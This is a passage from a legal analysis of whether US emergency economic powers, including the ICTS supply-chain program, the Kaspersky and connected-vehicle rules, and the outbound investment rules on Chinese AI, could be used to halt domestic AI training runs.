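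The Treasury did not appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, reported that on 18 March 2025 the Treasury asked the trial court to limit the judgment to the immutable contracts, since the appeals court had not clearly decided whether the changeable ones were property. Three days later the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list altogether, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the court. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) reports that the Treasury described the removal as an exercise of its "discretion" and cited "novel legal and policy issues".

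The Treasury then suggested that the case might be moot. The users objected that the department was trying to avoid a judgment so it could list Tornado Cash again, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. The trial judge refused to treat the case as moot and noted that the government had not ruled out new sanctions, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*. The Treasury gave up the designation without conceding the legal point. *Van Loon* binds only the federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so the government can still argue elsewhere that such software is property.

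### Four links between a foreigner and a thing

The phrase "foreign interest" can describe several quite different relationships. The table applies four of them to an AI developer.

| The foreigner's link | Example | Does he have an interest in the property? |
|---|---|---|
| He owns it | A foreign cloud company owns chips in a Texas data centre | Yes |
| He has a contract concerning it | A foreign customer pays to use a model online | In the contract, yes; in the model or the chips, disputed |
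| He owns shares in the company that holds it | A foreign fund owns 2% of the developer | In the shares, yes; in the developer's chips, disputed |
| He made it and sold it outright | A Taiwanese manufacturer sold the chips and collected the price | Probably not |

The simplest way for a foreigner to have an interest in property is to own it. After *Global Relief*, a foreigner counts as an owner if they get the benefit of the property, even when an American holds the title.

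The Treasury counts a contract as property, so a president could forbid an American company to perform a contract with a foreign customer. Whether the customer also has an interest in the equipment used to perform it depends on the terms. A lease, a mortgage or an option to buy gives the customer rights over particular equipment. A subscription to an online service normally does not, because the developer can run the service on whichever machines it likes. Willett similarly said that a homeowner may own the right to have his trash removed, but does not own the person who removes it.

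The government could answer that the Treasury's rules include indirect interests, and that the customer has one because it benefits from the chips. That seems too broad a reading of "interest", since few people would say that a diner has an interest in a restaurant's oven because he benefits from it.

Shareholders are a harder case because corporate law and sanctions law can differ on whether they have an interest in the company's property. Under corporate law, shareholders own the company and the company owns its property, so a president could freeze a foreigner's shares and dividends without freezing the company's machines. For sanctions, however, OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property Are Blocked* (2014) treats blocked persons who together own at least 50% of a company as having an interest in all of its property. Two blocked investors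 with 25% each would be enough to block the whole company.

Under OFAC's guidance, a company is not automatically blocked if blocked persons own less than 50% of it. OFAC advises Americans to "act with caution" if a blocked person has a significant stake or may control the company by other means, and warns that it may designate the company later. Some sanctions programs, such as the one on Cuba, cover a broader category of companies.

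The 50% threshold counts against the broad reading. Blocking orders typically cover all property in which the blocked person has an interest. If one share gave its holder an interest in everything the company owned, a sanctioned investor could block a large public company by buying a single share, and Americans would break the law whenever they did business with it. OFAC does not apply its rules that way. A government lawyer could argue that OFAC chose the 50% line for convenience and that the statute reaches further. That is possible, since the guidance does not rule out that a 49% owner has an interest. But courts would probably find it easier to attribute a company's property to a foreigner who controls it than to one of its thousands of passive investors.

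Goods that a foreigner has already sold are the weakest basis for the power. IEEPA requires that a foreigner "has" an interest, in the present tense, and a Taiwanese manufacturer that has delivered its chips and been paid ordinarily keeps none. While the manufacturer still owns the chips, a president could forbid an American company to buy them. Once the sale is complete, their Taiwanese origin is a foreign connection, but it does not by itself amount to a foreign interest in property.

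In practice, many buyers and sellers still have ties after a sale. The buyer may owe part of the price, with the machine as security, or may depend on the manufacturer for maintenance and updates. The manufacturer may also have sold the machine but only licensed the software that runs it. Each of these ties gives the government an argument that a foreigner still has an interest in the machine, though again the interest may be only in the debt, the service or the software, and not in the whole machine. Under the Commerce Department's version of the condition for the ICTS program, an interest in a contract to provide the technology or service also counts.

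## The technology supply-chain program

To use its ICTS program, which regulates the technology that Americans buy and use, the Commerce Department must show both a foreign interest in property and that someone tied to a foreign adversary designed, made, supplied or services the technology. An Ohio hospital that keeps its records on a Chinese company's servers could come under the program, but it could not if it rented the servers from a Swedish company, even though that company's interest in them would also satisfy IEEPA.

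### Two orders and two rules

Order 13873 covers "any acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of information and communications technology or services (Federal Register, 2019). The order defines these as products and services mainly intended to process, store, retrieve or communicate data electronically. AI models fit that definition, as do the chips and cloud services used to train them.

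The order prohibits a transaction only if three conditions hold:

- A foreign country or national has an interest in property that the transaction involves.
- A person whom a foreign adversary owns, controls, directs or has jurisdiction over designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology.
- The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

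The Secretary of Commerce decides, after consulting other departments, whether the supplier and the risk meet these conditions. The order bans nothing until the Secretary decides that they do, so no company had to stop buying or using anything when Trump signed it in May 2019.

Commerce proposed procedures in November 2019 and published an interim rule on 19 January 2021, the day before Trump left office. President Biden kept the program. His Order 14034 of 2021 listed factors for Commerce to consider when reviewing "connected software applications", such as phone apps that communicate over the internet. The factors include how sensitive the users are, what data the app collects and whether independent auditors check it. Commerce added them to its regulations in 2023. In December 2024 it replaced the interim rule with a final one, which has been in force since 4 February 2025.

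The interim rule covered some products only above a threshold of one million, such as one million home routers sold or people whose sensitive data a service held. The Commerce Department dropped these thresholds in the final rule because a product with few users can still be dangerous if those users have access to government secrets. The change matters for AI because a model that only its developer's staff can use might have a few hundred users.

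The final rule also lists artificial intelligence, advanced computing, semiconductors, drones and some data hosting among the technologies that Commerce may review. Commerce explained that its concern was risky transactions that involve these technologies and have a link to a foreign adversary, not the technologies in general.

### Who counts as an adversary's supplier

The Secretary of Commerce keeps the list of foreign adversaries, which includes China and Russia, and can add to it without following any set procedure. Commerce declined a suggestion from the public consultation that it rule out listing governments that have a defence treaty with the United States.

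The rule covers any company that is legally registered in an adversary country or has its headquarters or main place of business there. It also covers companies anywhere else that an adversary or its people control, so an American corporation can count as an adversary's supplier. Control can come from a majority or "dominant minority" of the votes, seats on the board or a contract, and it counts even if nobody has exercised it.

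Individuals count if they are citizens or residents of an adversary country and are not also American citizens or permanent residents. Taken literally, this covers a Chinese engineer in California on a temporary visa, and perhaps any software she helps to write. Read that way, the program would probably reach most large American AI developers. The Commerce Department rejected this reading, writing that merely employing such people would not trigger a review without other signs of an adversary's ownership, control or influence. That assurance appears in the explanation Commerce published with the rule, not in the rule's text, so a later Secretary could drop it without amending the rule, though a court would probably expect a reason for the change.

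Working with a company from an adversary country is riskier than hiring that country's citizens. Commerce gave the example of an American who develops an app with a company that an adversary controls. Commerce could review that app if it seemed dangerous.

A product can also fall under the program because of who maintains it. Under *§ 791.1 Purpose*, the opening section of the regulations in the eCFR, Commerce treats anyone who "operates, manages, maintains, repairs, updates, or services" a product as its supplier. A router that a Texas company designed and built could therefore be covered if a Chinese company maintained it.

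### Updates and the foreign interest

The Commerce Department reads the foreign-interest condition about as broadly as its words permit. Its rule defines an interest much as the Treasury's sanctions regulations do, and an interest in a service contract is enough. One commenter complained that a foreigner with a trivial stake could expose a transaction to review. The department replied that the stake alone would not be sufficient, because the technology must also come from an adversary's supplier, but it did not deny that a trivial stake would satisfy the foreign-interest condition.

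This reply gives some support to the broad reading of IEEPA. Commerce treats the foreign-interest requirement as easy to meet, and relies on a condition the president added to limit the program. But Commerce has had little need to test the limits of the definition, because a Russian or Chinese supplier usually has a substantial interest of its own.

Suppose an American factory bought a Chinese control computer in 2019 and paid for it in full. The maker has probably lost any interest in the machine, and the sale is too old for the program, which covers transactions initiated, pending or completed on or after 19 January 2021. But if the maker still sends updates under a service contract, Commerce treats those new services as new transactions, even if the contract is old. The maker counts as the supplier because it updates the computer, and its stake in the contract counts as a foreign interest.

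Commerce could then ban the updates. It is less certain whether Commerce could also forbid the factory to run the computer, because the maker's interest may be only in the contract. A government lawyer would point out that the rule covers transactions that "involve" property with a foreign interest, and argue that running the computer involves the contract that keeps it working.

A maintenance contract with a Dutch company would meet the foreign-interest requirement but not the foreign-adversary requirement. An American AI developer that depends on suppliers in friendly countries is usually in this position.

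### How a review works

The table sets the procedure now in force beside the dates of the Kaspersky case, which Commerce handled under the interim rule.

| Stage | The current rule | The Kaspersky case |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Another agency refers a transaction, or Commerce starts a review itself | The Justice Department referred the case on 25 August 2021 |
| Investigation | Commerce checks the conditions and may demand documents and sworn answers | Commerce issued a subpoena in May 2022 and met the company in July and September |
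| First consultation | Other agencies have 21 days to comment, but cannot block the next step | Commerce consulted them before October 2023 |
| Initial determination | Commerce gives written reasons and proposes a ban or protective terms | The company received it on 5 October 2023 |
| Reply | A party has 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension, to dispute the findings or offer changes | The company gave a briefing in December and wrote twice in January 2024 |
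| Final determination | Commerce seeks other agencies' agreement, then bans the transaction, allows it or allows it on terms | The Secretary signed the ban on 14 June 2024 |

Commerce sets no fixed level at which a risk becomes "undue" or "unacceptable". It considers what the product can do, how much control the adversary has over the supplier, how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether some milder measure would be enough. If Commerce allows a transaction with conditions and the company breaks them, Commerce can ban the transaction.

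The company gets the facts behind the proposal but has no right to see classified evidence. When a product has many unknown users, Commerce may notify only the supplier, so an American customer might first learn of a ban from the published notice. Companies cannot appeal within the department under the rule, though the Secretary can reconsider a decision. Commerce also removed the interim rule's wording about using the "least restrictive means", and the Secretary now orders whatever he or she considers necessary to address the risk from the transaction.

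Reviews are slow. The review of Kaspersky took almost three years, and as of December 2024 Commerce had never tried to pause a transaction during an investigation. The current rule gives Commerce 180 days from the initial determination to reach a final one, but the Secretary can extend this at will. To stop a training run that it feared would go wrong within a week, the government would have to use an exception that lets the Secretary depart from the procedures when following them would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security.

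### The ban on Kaspersky

The program's first final determination concerned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs the program.

Kaspersky Lab, Inc., the company that the bureau named, was a Massachusetts corporation and therefore a U.S. person under Order 13873. Its American charter did not protect it, just as Global Relief's had not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) identified several sources of foreign interest. A Russian company held the rights to the software, a British parent with headquarters in Moscow owned the American company, and a Swiss subsidiary sold licences to American users. The bureau also mentioned that Kaspersky stored threat data from North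 American users on Swiss servers. This last point seems the weakest of the four, because the location of data does not show who has an interest in it, but the bureau hardly needed it.

The risk arose because antivirus software runs in the core of a computer's operating system and can see every file. Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the Russian security services, which the company did not dispute. The bureau feared that Russia could use the software to copy Americans' data, install malware or withhold updates from chosen victims. This concern did not depend on how well the product caught viruses.

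Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing. The bureau thought this would achieve little while employees in Russia still had access to the systems. It also considered the company's technical safeguards inadequate, partly because they would not stop Kaspersky from deliberately holding back updates.

From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with U.S. persons for the banned products. From 29 September, it could not send them updates or run its online threat-detection network on their systems. From that date, no one in the United States could resell the software or build it into another product, including American companies with no corporate tie to Kaspersky. The bureau exempted training, consulting and threat-intelligence services that were purely informational.

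Ordinary users could keep the software they already had. The Bureau of Industry and Security said they would face no legal penalty for using it but would do so at their own risk, and it urged them to switch. Antivirus software gradually becomes useless without updates, so cutting off the supplier was probably enough without penalizing users.

Order 13873 includes "use" among the acts that Commerce can ban, but the bureau chose not to ban use in the Kaspersky case. An American AI developer already has its own weights and chips and does not depend on a supplier in Moscow to keep them running, so to halt its internal use or a training run, the government would have to ban the use itself. The Kaspersky case shows that Commerce can close down an adversary's business in the United States, but it is a poor precedent for telling an American company what it may run on its own computers.

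### Cars with Chinese or Russian connections

In January 2025 Commerce used the program against a whole class of products. Its connected-vehicle rule covers the hardware that links a car to outside networks, and the software that handles those links or drives the car automatically. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *Commerce Department publishes final rule to secure connected vehicle supply chain* (2025), the rule rests on Order 13873 and IEEPA. Commerce feared that China or Russia could extract data from cars or take control of them remotely.

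The rule took effect on 17 March 2025 and applies only to passenger vehicles, according to JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*. Carmakers and hardware importers certify every year that they comply, and a company that cannot do so may ask for an authorisation. Commerce investigated Kaspersky individually, but it does not investigate each supplier under this rule.

The software bans start with model year 2027. The hardware bans start with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts that have no model year. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian ownership or control face a broader ban from model year 2027. They may not sell new connected cars with the covered hardware or software in the United States, "even if the vehicle was made in the United States", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Thompson Hine's *BIS publishes final rule prohibiting the sale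 and importation of connected vehicles* (2025) notes that this ban applies regardless of who designed the technology. These manufacturers also may not use self-driving cars to offer commercial services in the country, according to Hogan Lovells' *US BIS final rule prohibits imports sales of connected vehicles and systems*, which would rule out a Chinese carmaker's robotaxi service in Phoenix.

This is a strong example of IEEPA controlling domestic business. A Chinese-owned company could build a car in Ohio with American workers and software and still be unable to sell it in the next town. But the foreign interest is easy to identify, because the Chinese owner has at least an indirect interest in the cars. If the owner holds at least half the company, that interest would meet even the Treasury's 50% test for sanctions.

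Ford's case shows that even a slight link to a foreign adversary can bring a car under the connected-car rule. In June 2026 AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported that Ford had asked Commerce for permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus from China. Ma (2026), in *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*, reports that Ford develops the car's software in the United States but installs it in China, and that the rule applies because of the installation. Ma was writing for a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in showing the rule's drawbacks, but he attributes the account to Ford, through Reuters. On 1 December Bea (2026), in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, still listed Ford among the carmakers that had requested authorisation.

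The Commerce Department's 2024 final rule had already provided a basis for this. American companies had asked the department to exempt their subsidiaries in adversary countries, and it refused because local law might compel a subsidiary to cooperate with the adversary regardless of who owned it. An American AI company with an engineering office in Shanghai would face the same objection.

Commerce has a lot of discretion over authorisations. The Chinese group Geely controls Polestar and owns Volvo's car business. According to ClubAlfa's *Polestar faces US sales ban because of Chinese software*, Commerce refused to authorise Polestar's sales from model year 2027 but let Volvo keep selling under certain conditions.

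Another exception, which better shows what Commerce is trying to prevent, let Chinese software stay in cars if a non-Chinese company took ownership of it before 17 March 2026. Jacobs's *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul* describes this rule. The exception led some Chinese firms to sell or spin off parts of their business. The Italian tyre company Pirelli, which sells tyres that send data to the cloud, came under pressure because the Chinese state company Sinochem owned 34% of it.

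So the same code could be illegal under one owner and legal under another. This makes sense if the danger is that Beijing might give the owner orders. But when people worry about losing control of an AI system, they see the code itself as the danger, and a new owner would not make it any safer.

Congress may soon build on the rule. A Senate defence bill for 2027 would keep vehicles that the rule prohibits off military sites, according to Mondaq's *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill*. If the bill passes, government lawyers could cite it as evidence that Congress accepts this use of IEEPA. They would struggle to extend that argument to technology with no link to an adversary.

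### Power equipment after the tariff ruling

Trump issued another order of this kind even after the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs. Order 14420, signed on 26 August 2026, declares an emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid. White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* (2026) describes a design very similar to the ICTS program's, with the Department of Energy in place of Commerce.

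The Department of Energy may ban the purchase, import, transfer or installation of equipment such as transformers, large batteries and control systems. As under Order 13873, it can do so only if a foreigner has an interest in the transaction, the equipment comes from a supplier with a specified foreign connection, and the risk is undue or unacceptable. The foreign governments concerned are those under American arms embargoes, chiefly China, and the department can add others. The long embargo list includes Cyprus, a member of the European Union, although the United States has suspended several listings.

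Besides banning new purchases, the order lets the department set conditions on the "continued use, operation, maintenance, servicing, or updating" of equipment that utilities installed before 26 August. The government could therefore regulate how an American utility runs a transformer it bought years ago.

IEEPA would still require a foreign interest in that transformer. The department has a reasonable argument that one exists if a Chinese manufacturer can reach the equipment remotely or has a contract to maintain it. It lacks that argument if the manufacturer delivered the transformer in 2015 and has had no contact with the utility since. A condition on the use of such a transformer would test whether Chinese origin alone is enough to establish a foreign interest.

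So far the order is better evidence of the president's view of IEEPA than of what the law allows. It restricted nothing immediately, and gave the Department of Energy until 24 December 2026 to write regulations. Under a similar order from 2020, the department issued only one ban, which the government revoked after Biden took office. The tariff decision concerned a power to tax imports, and the president evidently believes it left the power to ban equipment intact. The Court's remark about controlling "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce" gives him some support, at least where a utility is buying from abroad.

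### A model with no adversary behind it

Much of the ICTS program would suit an AI halt. Companies asked the Commerce Department to limit "use" to products delivered to consumers, which would have excluded research and testing, but the department refused. Running chips to train a model could therefore count as use, and so could giving a finished model to the developer's own staff. The risk condition would not be much of an obstacle either, because a system that nobody could control might well threaten "catastrophic effects" on critical infrastructure.

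Because of the supplier condition, the program does not cover a model trained by an American company if no adversary's supplier had a part in its chips, software, data or maintenance, however dangerous the model is. Commerce must end the review once it finds that the condition is not met. Evidence that China wanted to steal the model would not change this, because a thief is not the model's designer, manufacturer or supplier. The program protects Americans from technology that adversaries send into the country, not from the theft of American technology.

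A large developer might find it hard to prove that its supply chain was free of Chinese technology. Jacobs reports that carmakers struggle to trace Chinese code because their suppliers will not show it to them, and a data centre also contains equipment from many companies. If Commerce found a Chinese network switch in a data centre, it could ban the switch. But the Secretary's order has to address the risk from the transaction under review, and replacing the switch would normally do that, so an order to stop all training because of one switch would look like a pretext.

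The case would be different if the adversary had helped to make the model itself. If an American company built its product on weights that a Chinese laboratory had published, the laboratory would have developed part of the technology. Commerce could then plausibly ban the product, as long as the laboratory kept some foreign interest, such as rights under a licence. A Chinese investor with enough votes to control an American developer could also make that developer an adversary's supplier. The first company could escape the ban by starting again from an American model, and the second by buying out the investor. Neither step would exempt a company from an AI halt aimed at the danger of the technology.

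The Secretary controls the list of adversaries and could also widen the program by adding to it. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so if Taiwan were listed, almost every large American training run would meet the supplier condition. Such a listing is far-fetched, because Order 13873 defines an adversary by its seriously harmful conduct towards the United States, and a court could reject the listing of a friendly government as arbitrary.

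The president could more directly remove the supplier condition, because it comes from Order 13873 and not from IEEPA. A transaction would then need only one foreign link, a foreign interest in property. However, a ban on purely American technology would not address the threat that Trump declared in 2019, so the president would also have to identify another foreign threat.

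## The outbound investment rules on Chinese AI and chips

The outbound investment rule controls American investment in companies tied to foreign adversaries, while the ICTS program controls the technology that Americans get from them. Whether the investment rule applies depends on what the foreign company does, so an American fund may buy a Chinese restaurant chain but not a stake in a Chinese company that builds quantum computers. The rule binds the American investor because the US government has little power to tell a Chinese company what to develop.

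In Executive Order 14105, the White House told the Treasury to sort investments into two groups. Americans would have to report deals that "may contribute" to the threat from Chinese technology, and could not make deals that posed a "particularly acute" danger. The Treasury's regulations, 31 CFR Part 850, took effect on 2 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* notes that the government reviews foreign investments in the United States case by case but does not do so for outbound deals. Investors have to classify their own deals and are responsible for any mistakes.

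### Which investors and which deals

The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) defines a "U.S. person" as an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, including its foreign branches, or anyone in the United States. The definition covers a Brazilian student while she is in Boston and a Delaware company's branch in Singapore.

The rules apply only if the company receiving the money is a "covered foreign person", usually one that does listed work in chips, quantum technology or AI and is registered or has its headquarters or main place of business in China, Hong Kong or Macau. A company elsewhere also counts if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies hold at least half of its shares or votes. That could include a Delaware start-up if its Chinese owners are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States. A holding company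 in Dubai, for example, counts if it has a stake in Chinese developers and more than half of its revenue, income or spending is attributable to them.

Part 850 covers several ways of investing:

- buying shares, or debt that can convert into shares
- making a loan that carries a share of the profits or a say in running the company
- buying or leasing property in China to start a listed business there
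- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner, wherever the venture is located
- buying into a foreign fund that will probably invest in these Chinese sectors, if the fund then does so

The rule does not cover ordinary bank loans, most purchases of publicly traded shares, or stakes of up to $2 million as a passive partner in an investment fund. An investor who gets a board seat, or other rights beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder, loses these exceptions. The exceptions fit Biden's concern about the expertise and contacts that come with American money, since someone who buys a few listed shares from another investor provides neither.

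The Treasury can exempt a deal that serves the national interest. It can also "nullify, void, or otherwise compel the divestment" of a deal that breaks the ban, so an American fund might have to sell shares it has already bought.

Unlike Order 13873, Order 14105 does not repeat IEEPA's condition that a foreigner must have an interest in the property, but an investment in a Chinese company will nearly always meet that condition. The least obvious case is one American selling shares in a Chinese developer to another American. Even then, a share is a claim on the company that issued it, and it seems reasonable to say that the Chinese company has an interest in who holds that claim.

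### How the rule sorts chips and AI

For chips, whether an investment is banned or must only be reported depends mostly on how advanced the technology is. An American must report an investment in a Chinese company that designs, makes or packages ordinary chips. The rules ban the investment if the company designs the most powerful AI chips, makes processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or uses advanced packaging, which joins several chips into a single high-performance part. They also ban investment in companies that make chip-design software or the main machines for producing chips. The ban covers nearly all the listed work on quantum technology.

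How the rule applies to an AI system depends on what the system is for and how much computation went into training it. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

An American may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system with any of these features:

- The company intends it for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or designed it exclusively for one of those uses.
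- Its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.
- Its training used more than 10^24 FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

The lower limit for biology presumably reflects a fear that a smaller model could be dangerous if it specialises in genes or proteins.

An American must report the investment if none of these applies but the training used more than 10^23 FLOP. According to the National Law Review, this was the lowest figure the Treasury had considered. An American must also report an investment in a smaller system if the company intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or controlling robots, or if the system is designed partly for military or intelligence work but the company does not intend that use.

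The company has to develop the AI system, not merely use one. A Chinese bank that adjusts someone else's model for its own staff would not normally be covered.

### A fund buys shares in a Chinese developer

Suppose a Delaware venture fund wants to buy 5% of a private AI company in Hangzhou. The company's best model is a general-purpose chatbot trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 30 times the reporting threshold but less than a third of the general threshold for a ban. The fund may therefore buy the shares but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

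The result depends on what the model is for and how large it is:

| The company's model | Training | Under the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | The fund must report the deal |
| Model trained mainly on DNA sequences | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | The fund may not invest |
| General chatbot | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The fund may not invest |
| General chatbot | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | No duty |
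| Controller for warehouse robots | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | The fund must report the deal |
| System that chooses targets for the army | Any amount | The fund may not invest |

Some facts about the company or the deal can decide whether the fund may invest, whatever the model. If the Hangzhou company were on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names, the fund could not invest even if the model alone would require only a report. If the company's shares traded on a stock exchange, the fund could normally buy them without telling the Treasury, even if the model were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

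The timing of an investment can also matter. If the fund buys shares today and the company trains a much larger model next year, the new model should not make the old purchase unlawful, but the fund could not buy more. If the fund bought convertible debt instead, it might have to check the rule both at purchase and at conversion, because the rule can treat the conversion into shares as a separate transaction, and the model might be over the limit by then.

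### What an investor must know, and what it owes for its foreign companies

Most of these duties depend on what the American knows when the deal takes place. But the U.S. Treasury defines knowledge to include being aware that a fact is highly probable or having "reason to know" it, so the fund can't avoid these duties by asking no questions. The Treasury considers what the fund asked the company, what promises it obtained in the contract, whether it checked public databases and whether it ignored warning signs. The Hangzhou company's refusal to say how much computation it had used, for example, would be a warning sign.

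An investor who learns after a deal that the rules covered it has 30 days to report it. The Treasury may still penalize the investor if it decides that the investor should have known earlier.

The rule also covers investments that Americans make through foreign companies. A foreign company is a "controlled foreign entity" if an American holds more than half of its votes or its board's votes, is its general partner or, for a fund, is its investment adviser. The American must take "all reasonable steps" to stop the company from making a banned investment, and must report any deal it makes that an American would have to report. The Treasury looks for written agreements, staff training and audits when it judges whether the steps were reasonable. An American executive at an independent foreign fund has a narrower duty, and can usually meet it by staying out of the investment decision.

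These duties apply even to small deals. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) describes the first enforcement action, a $200,000 penalty for failing to report a fund's AI investment of roughly $92,000. Since the penalty was more than twice the investment, the Treasury must have relied on IEEPA's fixed maximum rather than the alternative of twice the transaction's value. That makes it a little easier to see how the government could fine a company for an unlawful training run, which has no obvious price.

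### Johnson's controls and Trump's tweet

American presidents claimed emergency power over investment abroad long before the contest over AI. In the 1960s the United States was paying out more dollars than it took in, and foreign governments could exchange their dollars for American gold. On 1 January 1968, President Johnson used section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act to issue Executive Order 11387. The order required anyone in the United States who owned at least 10% of a foreign business to get the Commerce Department's permission before sending capital abroad.

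The department set yearly limits by region and made them tightest for continental western Europe. Companies also had to bring home part of their foreign earnings. The controls lasted until 1974.

Johnson's program was in some ways much broader than Part 850, because it applied regardless of what the foreign business made or whether its government was friendly. Since IEEPA's property clause closely follows the one in section 5(b), the program is a good precedent for the claim that a president can restrict American companies' investments abroad.

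Johnson's program is a worse precedent for restricting what American firms do at home. He wanted dollars to stay in the United States, so a car company that could not expand in Belgium was free to build in Ohio. The program also relied on the Korean War emergency, which had nothing to do with dollars leaving the country, whereas IEEPA requires a link between the measure and the declared threat.

On 23 August 2019, during a tariff dispute with China, President Trump wrote on Twitter that American companies were "hereby ordered to immediately start looking for an alternative to China", and told them to make their products in the United States. When reporters doubted his power to do this, he referred them to the "Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977" and added, "Case closed!" Two days later he said he had no plan to use the Act.

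The tweets did not bind anyone. Trump never declared an emergency over the matter or signed an order, so the episode shows what he thought the law allowed, but no court had anything to rule on.

Part of Trump's claim is plausible. After declaring a suitable emergency, a president could probably forbid new investments in China and payments to Chinese suppliers, because foreigners have an obvious interest in that property. This could force many companies to leave China. But Trump also told the companies to bring production home, and a new factory in Ohio might involve no foreign property, in which case IEEPA would not cover it.

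Part 850 is much narrower than the tweet. It lets an American company keep funding the listed work that its Chinese subsidiary was already doing before January 2025.

### The COINS Act

On 18 December 2025 Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which Congress had included in the annual defence bill. Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) says the act largely adopts the existing bans and reporting duties. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) lists the countries it covers besides China: Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro regime lasts, Venezuela. The act also adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound, to the listed technologies. The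 Treasury may add more technologies after consulting congressional committees and the public.

These changes do not take effect until the Treasury writes new regulations, which are due by 13 March 2027. Part 850 remains in force until then.

The Act adds Title VIII to the Defense Production Act rather than amending IEEPA. The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that lets the president steer industry for national defence, for example by making a factory fill military orders first. Title VIII covers Americans' transactions with foreign companies in the listed technologies, not AI development in general, so it does not apply to an American laboratory that trains a model with American money.

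### The proposal to drop the thresholds

The Treasury published its draft of the new regulations on 22 October 2026 and asked for comments by 7 December. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months.

For AI, the draft drops the distinctions in the table above. It would ban covered investments in any covered foreign company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's size or purpose, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). The Delaware fund could not buy the private shares in the Hangzhou company even if the company made a small AI program for scheduling deliveries. The draft calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 requires agencies to use that term, but the ban would not be limited to especially powerful systems.

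A company would also count as a developer if it built a product that extended someone else's model. The only express exception is for using a ready-made system internally and not commercially. The exceptions for publicly traded shares would stay much the same, according to the National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). The new ban would most affect venture capital and other private deals.

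The Treasury says that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can now distinguish advanced models, and that it has become harder to separate a system's military uses from its other uses. The first point is a serious concession, because anyone who copied the FLOP thresholds into an order against American developers would have to explain why they were good enough for that purpose after the Treasury had given up on them for Chinese developers.

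The draft would also drop the language on criminal punishment while keeping IEEPA's maximum civil penalty, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### Did Congress endorse the power or supply it?

A government lawyer could argue that the COINS Act endorsed Biden's use of IEEPA to restrict American investors. Congress knew about his program, and it adopted and extended it. It told the Treasury to "amend, terminate, supersede, revoke, or streamline" the requirements in Part 850, according to Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025). That instruction implies that the requirements were already in effect. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) similarly says that the Act shows the program's "continuing vitality".

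But Congress can approve of a policy without thinking that the president had the power to adopt it. For example, Congress ratified Roosevelt's credit controls, although a House committee later thought they had exceeded the statute.

An opponent could argue that Congress passed the Act because the program needed a statute. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* says that a large part of the Act's purpose was to give the program its own statutory basis. Blank Rome's *The COINS Act* notes that Biden issued his order after several attempts at legislation had failed. The opponent could ask why members of Congress spent years trying to grant the president this power if IEEPA already gave it to him. Those failed bills might also matter to a judge applying the major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress for powers of vast importance.

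But Congress had good reasons to pass a statute even if Biden's order was lawful. A later president could have revoked the order or let the emergency lapse. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* points out that ending the program would now effectively require congressional action, and that the Act authorises money for staff.

Endorsement therefore seems the better inference, but Congress endorsed only limits on American money going to foreign technology companies under hostile governments. An American AI developer could accept this and still argue that nobody had endorsed a power over its own training runs. The developer might add that Congress was thinking about dangerous AI when it wrote the Act and chose to regulate only investments abroad. That argument is weak too, because a law about investment is not an obvious place to set rules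 for American laboratories.

The Act may also make Part 850 less useful as a precedent. The Treasury's draft is based on the Defense Production Act, so once the draft takes effect, new investments will come under a specific statute and the IEEPA rule will govern only older ones.

### What training size adds

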